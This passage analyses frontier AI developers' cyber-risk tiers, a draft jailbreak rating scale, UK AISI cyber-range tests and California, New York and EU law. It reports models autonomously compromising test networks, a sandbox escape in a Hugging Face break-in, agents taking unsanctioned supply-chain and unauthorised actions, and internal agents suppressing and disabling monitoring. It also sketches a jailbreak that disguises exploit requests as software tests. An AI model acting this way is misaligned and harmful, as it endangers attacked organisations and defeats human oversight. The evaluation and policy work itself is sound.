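Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*, also from February 2025, grades offensive cyber ability as low, medium, high or critical. Amazon's *Frontier Model Safety Framework*, from the same month, has a single "critical capability threshold", based on how much a model helps a moderately skilled attacker. The table uses these 2025 texts, but Meta has since updated its framework, so its current wording may differ.

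| Developer | Cyber threshold | What crossing it requires | Who decides | Early warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind (2026) | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | Safety case before outside release; Level 2+ security, or security that Google judges adequate | An unnamed "governance function" | Alert threshold |
| Meta (2025) | Critical: uniquely enables a catastrophic attack, and Meta can't mitigate the risk | Stop development | A leadership team | High, which bars release until the risk falls |
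| Microsoft (2025) | High or critical grade for offensive cyber operations | Safeguards before release; a pause if Microsoft can't mitigate the risk | Executive officers or their delegates | Leading indicators, which trigger deeper tests |
| Amazon (2025) | Material help for a moderately skilled attacker to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Safeguards before public release | Senior executives | No lower tier |
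| OpenAI (2025) | Critical: unaided zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems, or novel complete attacks | Safeguards during development; a halt until OpenAI specifies standards | Leadership, which the board can overrule | High |
| Anthropic (2026) | None in its Responsible Scaling Policy | Nothing under that policy | Anthropic, at its discretion | None |

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has used yet another measure. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that outside testers found the model's ability to carry out complete attacks to be below that of a human professional. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company says it released the newer model with safeguards "appropriate for its capability threshold", such as training it to refuse. A comparison with a human professional is easy to understand, but an attacker can run a thousand copies of a mediocre model and can't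 hire a thousand professionals.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

### One browser exploit under each policy

Suppose a model finds unknown flaws in a hardened browser and exploits them without human help, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests. Suppose also that the model has succeeded against only one browser and that its developer plans a general release.

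The model would very probably cross Amazon's threshold. If it needs no expert help, it greatly assists a moderately skilled attacker, and Amazon would have to add safeguards before releasing it publicly.

Meta's scenario is the closest match to the browser attack, but one success isn't "reliable" exploitation. Meta would probably rate the model at least high and hold back the release until safeguards reduced the risk. If further tests showed the model could carry out the attack repeatedly, and Meta had no effective safeguard, Meta would have to stop development. That is the strictest duty in the table, though Meta can avoid it by concluding that its safeguards are good enough.

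OpenAI would have good grounds to rate the model High and require safeguards before release. It could rate the model Critical, which imposes duties during development, only if it inferred that the model would succeed against "many" systems.

The result at Google is harder to predict. The exploit would be a strong reason to raise an alert, but Google would still have to estimate how much the model reduced the cost of a serious attack. If the model crossed the critical level, Google would have to improve its security and write a safety case, but could continue development while writing it.

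Microsoft would test the model in more depth and grade it. A high or critical grade would require safeguards and approval from Microsoft executives. Anthropic would have no cyber-related obligations under its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The same exploit could therefore stop development at one company and trigger no duty under another's main policy. If one model is rated "Critical" and another is not, a buyer can't tell from the ratings which is better at hacking. Nor can the buyer tell which company took more care, because Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without any tier and OpenAI sold a Critical model to the public.

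### Rating the jailbreak instead of the model

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published a draft of version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which rates individual weaknesses in a model's cyber safeguards rather than the model itself. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the draft before then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

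The Forum scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components. The first two measure severity and the other two measure likelihood:

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Adds nothing to what existing tools or models offer | Gives roughly the ability of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
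| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it throughout | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, special access or special infrastructure to find | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating that runs from low to critical. Capability gain counts most and sets a floor and a ceiling for the rating. For instance, a jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may add nothing to an attacker's capabilities, because criminals already sell that service. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak that scores zero can still be harmful, but that ordinary security practice should deal with it.

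In a hypothetical jailbreak of a public model, an attacker writes a template that disguises a request for an exploit as a software test. The model then writes working exploits for programs that handle file uploads, like the hospital's. The exploits are better than those from freely available tools but worse than those the model would write without safeguards, so capability gain might score 2. The template works on several upload programs but nothing else, which suggests 1 for scope. A novice only has to paste it in, so deployment scores 3. A skilled team needed weeks to find it, so discovery might score 1. The total is 2 + 1 + 3 + 1 = 7 out of 12, and the rating would probably fall between low and critical.

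Someone then posts the template on a public forum. Discovery rises to 3 and the total to 9, although neither the model nor the template has changed. Six months later, an open-weight model that refuses nothing can write the same exploits. Capability gain drops to 0 and the total returns to 7, but the ceiling now limits the rating to the bottom of the scale. The two totals of 7 describe very different situations, so anyone who publishes a rating should publish the four scores with it.

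A jailbreak's severity rating is also separate from the model's capability rating. A jailbreak of a model that OpenAI rates Critical could be rated low if it unlocks only a trivial task. A jailbreak could be rated critical even on a model that OpenAI rates High, if it unlocks most of the model's hacking ability and that ability is well beyond what attackers could get elsewhere.

The Forum's draft closely resembles the one Anthropic published when it restored Fable 5, including the moving baseline. Tom's Hardware points out the similarity but could not confirm whether Anthropic helped write the Forum's draft.

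### Whether a shared scale would help

Attackers can choose the weakest model, so defenders need to know which one it is. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with its predecessor. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four frontier models under the same conditions and found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest, covering cyber and several kinds of weapon, and none for the two strongest. A developer could truthfully report that its new model resists jailbreaks much better than the last one, even if that model is one of the two weakest.

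A shared scale would also help people decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Google has another reason to want common rules: it argues that some safeguards and security measures protect society only if the whole industry adopts them. That is true of stolen or misused models in general, but it also gives a company a convenient reason not to do more than its rivals.

Microsoft's guidance gives a reason not to rate a jailbreak technique by itself. Kumari's *Explained* reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as whether someone got unauthorised access to data. The same jailbreak could produce an offensive paragraph in one product and expose patient records in another, where the model is an agent with access to a hospital's database. The Forum's four components describe what the jailbreak unlocks but don't account for what a particular customer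 has connected the model to.

The security industry has faced this problem with software flaws. For about two decades it has rated their severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It later added EPSS, which estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw, and SSVC, which helps an organisation decide how urgently to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from all three, including that a severity score isn't enough for a hospital to decide what to patch first. The Forum's rating takes some account of likelihood, but customers would still have to consider their own circumstances.

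The moving baseline is a more serious weakness. It keeps the scale focused on what attackers gain, but a score from 2026 won't mean the same as a score from 2028. It also lets one developer's careless release lower the rating of every other developer's jailbreaks. If companies fixed only highly rated jailbreaks, standards could slip across the industry without anyone deciding to lower them.

A common scale for models would be harder to agree on than one for jailbreaks. The Forum says that setting and evaluating cyber thresholds is challenging, and its members disagree about whether to measure exploits, harm or help to a particular kind of attacker. Fixing one definition now could also make a bad one hard to change, and OpenAI's trouble with the word "many" suggests that this could easily happen.

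Developers could agree on shared tests before trying to agree on risk tiers. If each company had its model attack the same hardened browser with the same tools and token budget, and published every attempt, including the failures, buyers could compare the models directly. Each company could still assign its own rating to the result.

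## Tests by the UK AI Security Institute and other government evaluators

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the nearest thing to a shared test. It gives models from several developers the same cyber exercises and publishes how often each model succeeds, on what kind of task and with what budget. It doesn't assign a tier, and its results don't oblige anyone to act. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 press release from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the institute's main report gives decision makers data but no policy recommendations. AISI can therefore publish success rates without first defining "many" or "hardened", but readers have to judge for themselves how serious the risk is.

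### Graded tasks and time horizons

AISI began testing cyber ability in 2023, at first by questioning chatbots. It then built capture-the-flag exercises in four grades: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI says an apprentice task suits someone with less than a year's experience and an expert task typically requires more than ten years. The models' success rate on apprentice tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert tasks 73% of the time.

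The grades show roughly whose work a model can do, but they are too coarse to measure how fast models improve. For that, AISI uses a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow suite and asked experts to estimate the times for the rest. It then runs each model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

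AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the best models over time. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows each year by a factor of

2^(12/d)

which is about 2.8 for the old estimate and 5.9 for the new one. The revision doesn't depend on any single model, since leaving one out gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other researchers have found similar rates. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the software engineering tests of METR, a research nonprofit, and The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research found 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024.

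The figure became less precise as it reached the public. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reports on a letter that the minister Liz Kendall sent to business leaders in April 2026, and attributes to AISI the finding that model "capabilities" double every four months. A four-month doubling time would mean eightfold growth a year instead of sixfold. The estimate also covers only the length of certain tasks, and a model that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous.

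### Why the newest models ran off the scale

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than either trend predicted. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to eight hours should take about 23 months. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview less than seven months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, and the model completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model of its day, so this comparison probably exaggerates the jump, though it was still large.

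AISI can't determine how long the models' time horizons are. A model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, so measuring it requires tasks that the model fails more than a fifth of the time. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and a model that solves everything in the suite might have a horizon of 15 hours or 150. Even if the models had failed some of the six long tasks, six would be a weak basis for an estimate, particularly as AISI has few human timings for them.

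AISI had already made the tests harder by limiting models to 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps results comparable from year to year, but those results understate what a model can do. That suits a public body tracking a trend, but it would be the wrong choice for a developer deciding whether its model has crossed a threshold, because that decision calls for the best performance testers can get.

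The token limit also explains why AISI gives two results for GPT-5.5 on the six long tasks. The model solved five of them on every attempt with the limit, and all six on every attempt without it.

A second apparent inconsistency is GPT-5.5's rank, which depends on the version of Mythos Preview it is compared with. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's result from April. In May, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in 6 of 10. Even that gap is weak evidence of a real difference. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had nine successes in total, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that their scores differed by at least three. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI concluded more broadly that the recent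 gains were not limited to one family of models.

### Two networks without defenders

AISI turned to cyber ranges partly because public flag exercises represented defensive monitoring poorly, according to Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the institute's early ranges. The range results for the models discussed here are:

| Range | Model | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
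| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, first version | None |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

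"The Last Ones" is a company network of about 20 machines in four sections, according to AISI. The attacker starts with a foothold and must complete 32 steps to take over the whole network. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. The average number of steps is useful because a model that reaches step 31 and one that fails at step 2 would both score zero on completed attacks.

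"Cooling Tower" has only seven steps but simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office IT systems that lead to the industrial equipment, so its failure revealed little about whether it could attack the equipment itself. Within weeks, the newer version had completed the range. AISI concluded that a developer can considerably raise a model's capability between tests without releasing a new model. A risk rating based on an early version can go out of date when the developer improves the model.

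More computing also raises the scores. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models on these ranges, found that each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same amount of progress, without leveling off by the study's limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker with more money could exceed that limit.

Neither network had defenders, so in April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI said it would need harder ranges to learn more.

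### Zero Energy

The hardest of the new ranges, Zero Energy, took five months to build. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, a US security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, helped review the design. The network has separate systems of user accounts for the company's offices, its administrators and its researchers. It also has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, and automated protection on individual machines.

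Most importantly, the designers of Zero Energy tried to build a secure network. AISI planted no way in, and the designers did not know whether one existed. On "The Last Ones", by contrast, the model has to find a route that the designers put there.

The models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to obtain the password hash of the chief administrator's account in the research section, and gave them no hints or internet access. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and an attacker can often use a stolen Windows hash to log in without knowing the password.

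GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. By the same arithmetic that applies to a run of failures, 12 successes in 12 independent attempts imply a true success rate of at least

0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

at 95% confidence. That is impressive reliability, but it applies only to this network. Running the test a hundred more times would not show how the models would do on a different one.

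GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both models always succeed at Zero Energy, so the test can now distinguish them only by time and cost.

The result surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian news report, adds that AISI had raised its forecasts throughout the year and that progress was still faster than it predicted.

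The testers also noticed that the models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools, drawing on knowledge of cryptography and the inner workings of operating systems. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges and took it as a sign that the models can do more than the test recorded.

### How hardened the network was

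The result should be discounted a little because an error in the router's settings let the models fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could therefore reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". In the hospital example, the attacker could already connect to the servers behind the upload program but would not have a password for any of them.

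AISI had also switched off a group of Windows protections because they worked badly in a simulated network. One of them, Credential Guard, makes it harder to steal login secrets from a computer's memory. Switching it off was a weakness in the test, because the goal was to steal a login secret, but nobody knows whether doing so made the task easier. The machines also lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.

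Other differences from a real company are harder to weigh. Zero Energy is small and uses no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. It also has no staff who might click on a malicious link and no forgotten old computers, both of which usually help attackers in real networks. The router error spoiled AISI's plan to test the whole attack from the outside, but it didn't make the network unrealistically weak, because real networks also have badly configured routers.

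In July, before Zero Energy, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Cheating is harder to define on a range with no planted route, because any way in that the designers missed is a legitimate discovery. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation in the next version and to test models from both inside and outside the network, which should show how much the head start helped.

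### What the NCSC made of it

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, published his interpretation of the results alongside AISI's. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh said the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today, and give no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alerts. The median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a security team plenty of time to notice the attack if it was detectable.

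Haigh still called the result a significant step up. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This inference is reasonable because many real networks are less secure than Zero Energy, but it is much weaker than the headlines suggested, since the share could be small.

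Safeguards matter most for how soon ordinary criminals could do this. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one has stricter protections, according to TRT Haber's Turkish news report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair point about GPT-6.2 Astra, but it will not apply to open-weight models. Haigh expects those to reach Astra's level during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that they lag by four to six months. The earliest date would be January 2027, four months after GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026.

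### The American evaluator

AISI was working with its US counterpart, CAISI, before CAISI's recent disputes. The UK and US governments agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and to share access, research and staff. AISI and CAISI, which then had a different name, went on to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to AISI's index of publications. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models on cyber ability.

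CAISI tests closed models as part of the government's dealings with their developers, as it did with GPT-5.6 and Fable 5. The public learned of the favourable verdict on Fable's safeguards from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in sharing it. A verdict published without details of the tests is much less useful to outsiders than AISI's run counts and list of caveats.

The American process for testing models before release is voluntary, so an unfavourable CAISI finding can't block a release by itself. It can still contribute to a delay, as CAISI's further tests of GPT-5.6 may have done. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, so after the order against Anthropic, a developer that ignored a bad result would have to consider how another part of the department might respond.

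AISI has no comparable department behind it. Developers give it access voluntarily, and in October 2026 it again received major American models before their release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release systems whose risks they can't control. They are not currently required to comply, but he promised to legislate wherever necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, responded that the government's plans included no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

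AISI could be reluctant to publish bad news, because a developer that disliked its findings could withhold its next model. There is some evidence against this. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. It also disclosed a failure of its own, in which agents under test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI later examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident, and it has changed the security of its tests. Government testers take on some of the same risks as the laboratories when they run the strongest models with safeguards off.

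### Confirmation, correction and timing

AISI said that Zero Energy supports OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the Critical threshold. OpenAI had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating at its launch in November, after giving it to GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber. AISI's support is credible because AISI sells neither model and built the test itself.

Zero Energy helps most with the condition that OpenAI's own evidence supported least, which is devising new end-to-end strategies for attacking hardened targets. The models had only a general goal, faced a network that specialists had tried to secure, and came up with techniques that AISI had not seen on its ranges before. The condition doesn't include the word "many", so one network may be enough. The main gap concerns the "end-to-end" requirement, because the models started further inside the network than AISI intended and never had to hide. GPT-6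 Astra's failure to solve Irregular's hardest challenges is another reason for some caution. On balance, Zero Energy makes the Critical rating considerably easier to defend than it was in September, though it doesn't prove that the models could carry out the whole attack on a well-guarded hospital.

The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol also fits OpenAI's tiers, since OpenAI rated Sol High and Sol never solved the range. This shows a large difference in ability between the models on either side of OpenAI's threshold. It can't show that OpenAI set the threshold in the right place, because a harder or easier test might have separated two other models just as clearly.

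AISI's work on safeguards corrects OpenAI's account more than it confirms it. Astra never attacked the tempting target in OpenAI's imitations of the Hugging Face break-in. It did worse in AISI's simulations of supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others depend on. For example, an agent working for the hospital might try to slip code into the upload program at the company that maintains it. The two findings are compatible, since OpenAI trained and tested Astra with the Hugging Face break-in in mind and AISI tested a different kind of attack. But AISI's finding is a good reason not to treat a clean score on one kind of misbehaviour as evidence about the others. It doesn't affect the Critical rating, which concerns only ability.

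These results came too late to affect the ratings. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) appeared on 1 December, almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its launch, but the model had been on sale for about two weeks when AISI published the result. OpenAI may have seen the result earlier. If it had contradicted OpenAI's rating, no British rule would have required the company to delay the release or change the rating.

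AISI expects to test models from other developers on the Zero Energy range. Gemini 4 Carbon would be especially useful to test because it beat GPT-6 Astra on ExploitGym, yet no one has rated it Critical. If Carbon also solved the range every time, buyers would have evidence that the two models pose a similar risk, and that evidence would be much better than the companies' own labels.

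## California and EU law: when a company's own tiers become legal duties

Unlike Britain, California and the European Union regulate how developers assess the risks of their models. Both give some legal force to the scales of cyber risk that developers write for themselves, instead of writing their own. In California, a large developer that breaks its own published safety policy also breaks state law. OpenAI has responded to both sets of rules with one document, which repeats the definition of Critical but leaves out the promise to halt development.

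### California's duty to follow a published policy

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to "large" developers, which are those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

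A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, the developer must explain how it sets capability thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its models' files and manages the risks of using its models internally. Because the developer must comply with what it writes, its voluntary scale becomes legally binding. If the framework lists a certain safeguard as necessary for models at a certain tier, the developer has to provide it.

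The act says little about what the scale should contain. Thresholds "may include" several tiers, so a developer could set a single, very high threshold and still comply. It could also weaken its framework later, as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore take a legal risk if they promise a lot and fall short, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to recommend promising less.

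When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, which the public does not see. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance, but this ban does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

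Only California's Attorney General can seek the act's penalties, so a customer or competitor who thinks OpenAI ignored its own tiers can't sue for them. The penalties are capped at $1 million per violation. Legislators reduced the cap from $10 million before they passed the bill, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Employees who work on safety incidents have some protection if they report a violation, which matters because outsiders rarely see how a company applies its framework.

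### What California counts as a catastrophe

The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

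If a model acting alone shuts down every hospital that runs the flawed upload program and 60 patients are seriously injured, the incident meets the definition. If a criminal gang gets the same model to write the exploit and then runs the attack itself, the same harm is much harder to fit into the definition, because expert-level help counts for weapons of mass destruction but not for hacking.

The definition therefore matches OpenAI's Critical tier, which emphasizes acting without human help, better than it matches ordinary criminal misuse. The act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a developer might argue in court that its promises about human hackers are not legally enforceable.

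The rules on incidents are narrower still, because most kinds of incident count as a "critical safety incident" only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has occurred. If a foreign state stole Astra's files, the theft would not be reportable as unauthorised access until it led to death or injury. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

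KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that OpenAI did not have to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, on the grounds that the act covers only incidents that cause injury or catastrophic harm and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Both reasons are a little too simple. The act also covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, as long as this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The exclusion applies to tests designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking.

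OpenAI may still have had no duty to report, because getting around a barrier is not necessarily deception. A later case looks closer to the definition. According to the state's account in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Incident reports are exempt from public-records requests, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI filed one. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027.

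State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, told KQED that it was still a strong law but that the work was not finished. The break-in is good evidence that more work is needed, because the act was meant to warn the state about dangerous models but probably did not require a warning about the best-known case so far.

### New York's similar law

New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Under the terms she announced, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law also creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply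 when OpenAI released Astra.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's 15 days, but a short deadline helps only if the definition of an incident covers the events officials need to know about.

### The European Union's acceptance decision

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The act's voluntary Code of Practice sets out the framework developers should write to manage these risks, and developers that don't follow the code must show that they comply in some other way. Nolan describes a policy like the Preparedness Framework as mandatory under the act, which is imprecise because the code that calls for one is voluntary.

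The code requires developers to assess four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI defines cyber offence for this purpose as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". That includes the gang that uses a model to write its hospital exploit, so the EU rules cover a kind of misuse that California's definition largely leaves out.

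Under the code, a developer sorts each risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, or uses other criteria where tiers don't suit the risk. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is too high, the developer must reduce it or keep the model off the market. OpenAI already used a similar procedure, in which a Safeguards Report followed a Capabilities Report.

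The tiers must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. A scale is of little use for spotting new dangers once a model has reached the top tier. But OpenAI has rated several models Critical, and its framework for EU purposes has no higher cyber tier, so OpenAI seems to need a fourth tier or some other way to judge such models.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts. It can also ask the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model, or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, a far stronger deterrent than California's $1 million per violation.

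The Commission's power to evaluate a model matters at least as much as the fines. The Commission could test Astra and reach its own view of the risk. California can punish a company for departing from its own framework, but SB 53 gives officials no power to test a model themselves.

### The same tiers in OpenAI's legal framework

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework to its legal obligations. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under California's act and the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. It has three tiers for cyber offence:

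| Tier | What the model can do | Equivalent in the Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give help equal to public resources, or material help with attacks that use known methods | None |
| 2 | Give small organisations substantial help by removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks | High |
| 3 | Produce zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of complete attack | Critical |

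Tier 3 repeats both conditions for Critical, including the phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems". A model that OpenAI rates Critical must therefore also be in Tier 3, unless the company interprets the same words in two ways. The legal version adds examples, such as adapting to hardened defences and sustaining a complete operation without human help. These might help a regulator interpret the definition, but they don't define "many".

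Tier 2 repeats the two ways a model can qualify as High and adds that the help goes to "small organizations". Its examples include long, stealthy campaigns and enough consistency to spread damage or avoid discovery. These examples resemble the skills OpenAI tested when it first treated a model as High, so the legal text seems to reflect how the company had come to interpret that tier.

The two frameworks define their tiers similarly but differ in what follows from them. Under the Preparedness Framework, a High or Critical rating triggers particular kinds of safeguard. The Frontier Governance Framework attaches no specific safeguard to any tier. In it, OpenAI instead promises to tailor its measures to the model's ability and the planned release, and to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A regulator could therefore easily establish that Astra belongs in Tier 3 but still find it hard to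 say what OpenAI had to do about it.

OpenAI promises to document why it considers a risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. For models covered by EU law, it also promises to update its report if further training materially changes what the model can do. This second promise is useful, given how much Mythos Preview improved between two of AISI's tests.

### A lower bar for harm

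The legal framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. If those mean at least 2,000 deaths and at least $200 billion, the legal threshold is 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for losses.

OpenAI did not lower its capability tiers to match. This is odd, because a model might help cause $1 billion in damage just by helping criminals use known methods against many badly protected hospitals. That sounds more like Tier 1, since the model would not need to be able to break into many hardened systems.

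Keeping the same tiers is defensible, because attackers could already do that kind of damage with older tools, so a weak model may add little to the risk even when the possible harm is large. OpenAI also says that it considers both the scale and the probability of harm, whatever the tier. But it does not explain why thresholds designed for one level of harm also suit a far lower one. A regulator should ask why before treating a Tier 1 result as reassuring.

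A smaller mismatch is that California counts serious injuries towards its total of 50, whereas OpenAI's definition mentions only "fatalities". A hospital attack that seriously injured 60 patients would meet the state's test but not OpenAI's. OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it covers catastrophic risks as California defines them, so the difference is probably careless drafting.

### Whether the halt clause carries over

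The Frontier Governance Framework does not include the promise to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate standards. The closest it comes is a statement that OpenAI will not *deploy* a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds sufficient safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". This implies that development might stop if the risk were unacceptable, but OpenAI does not say that it would.

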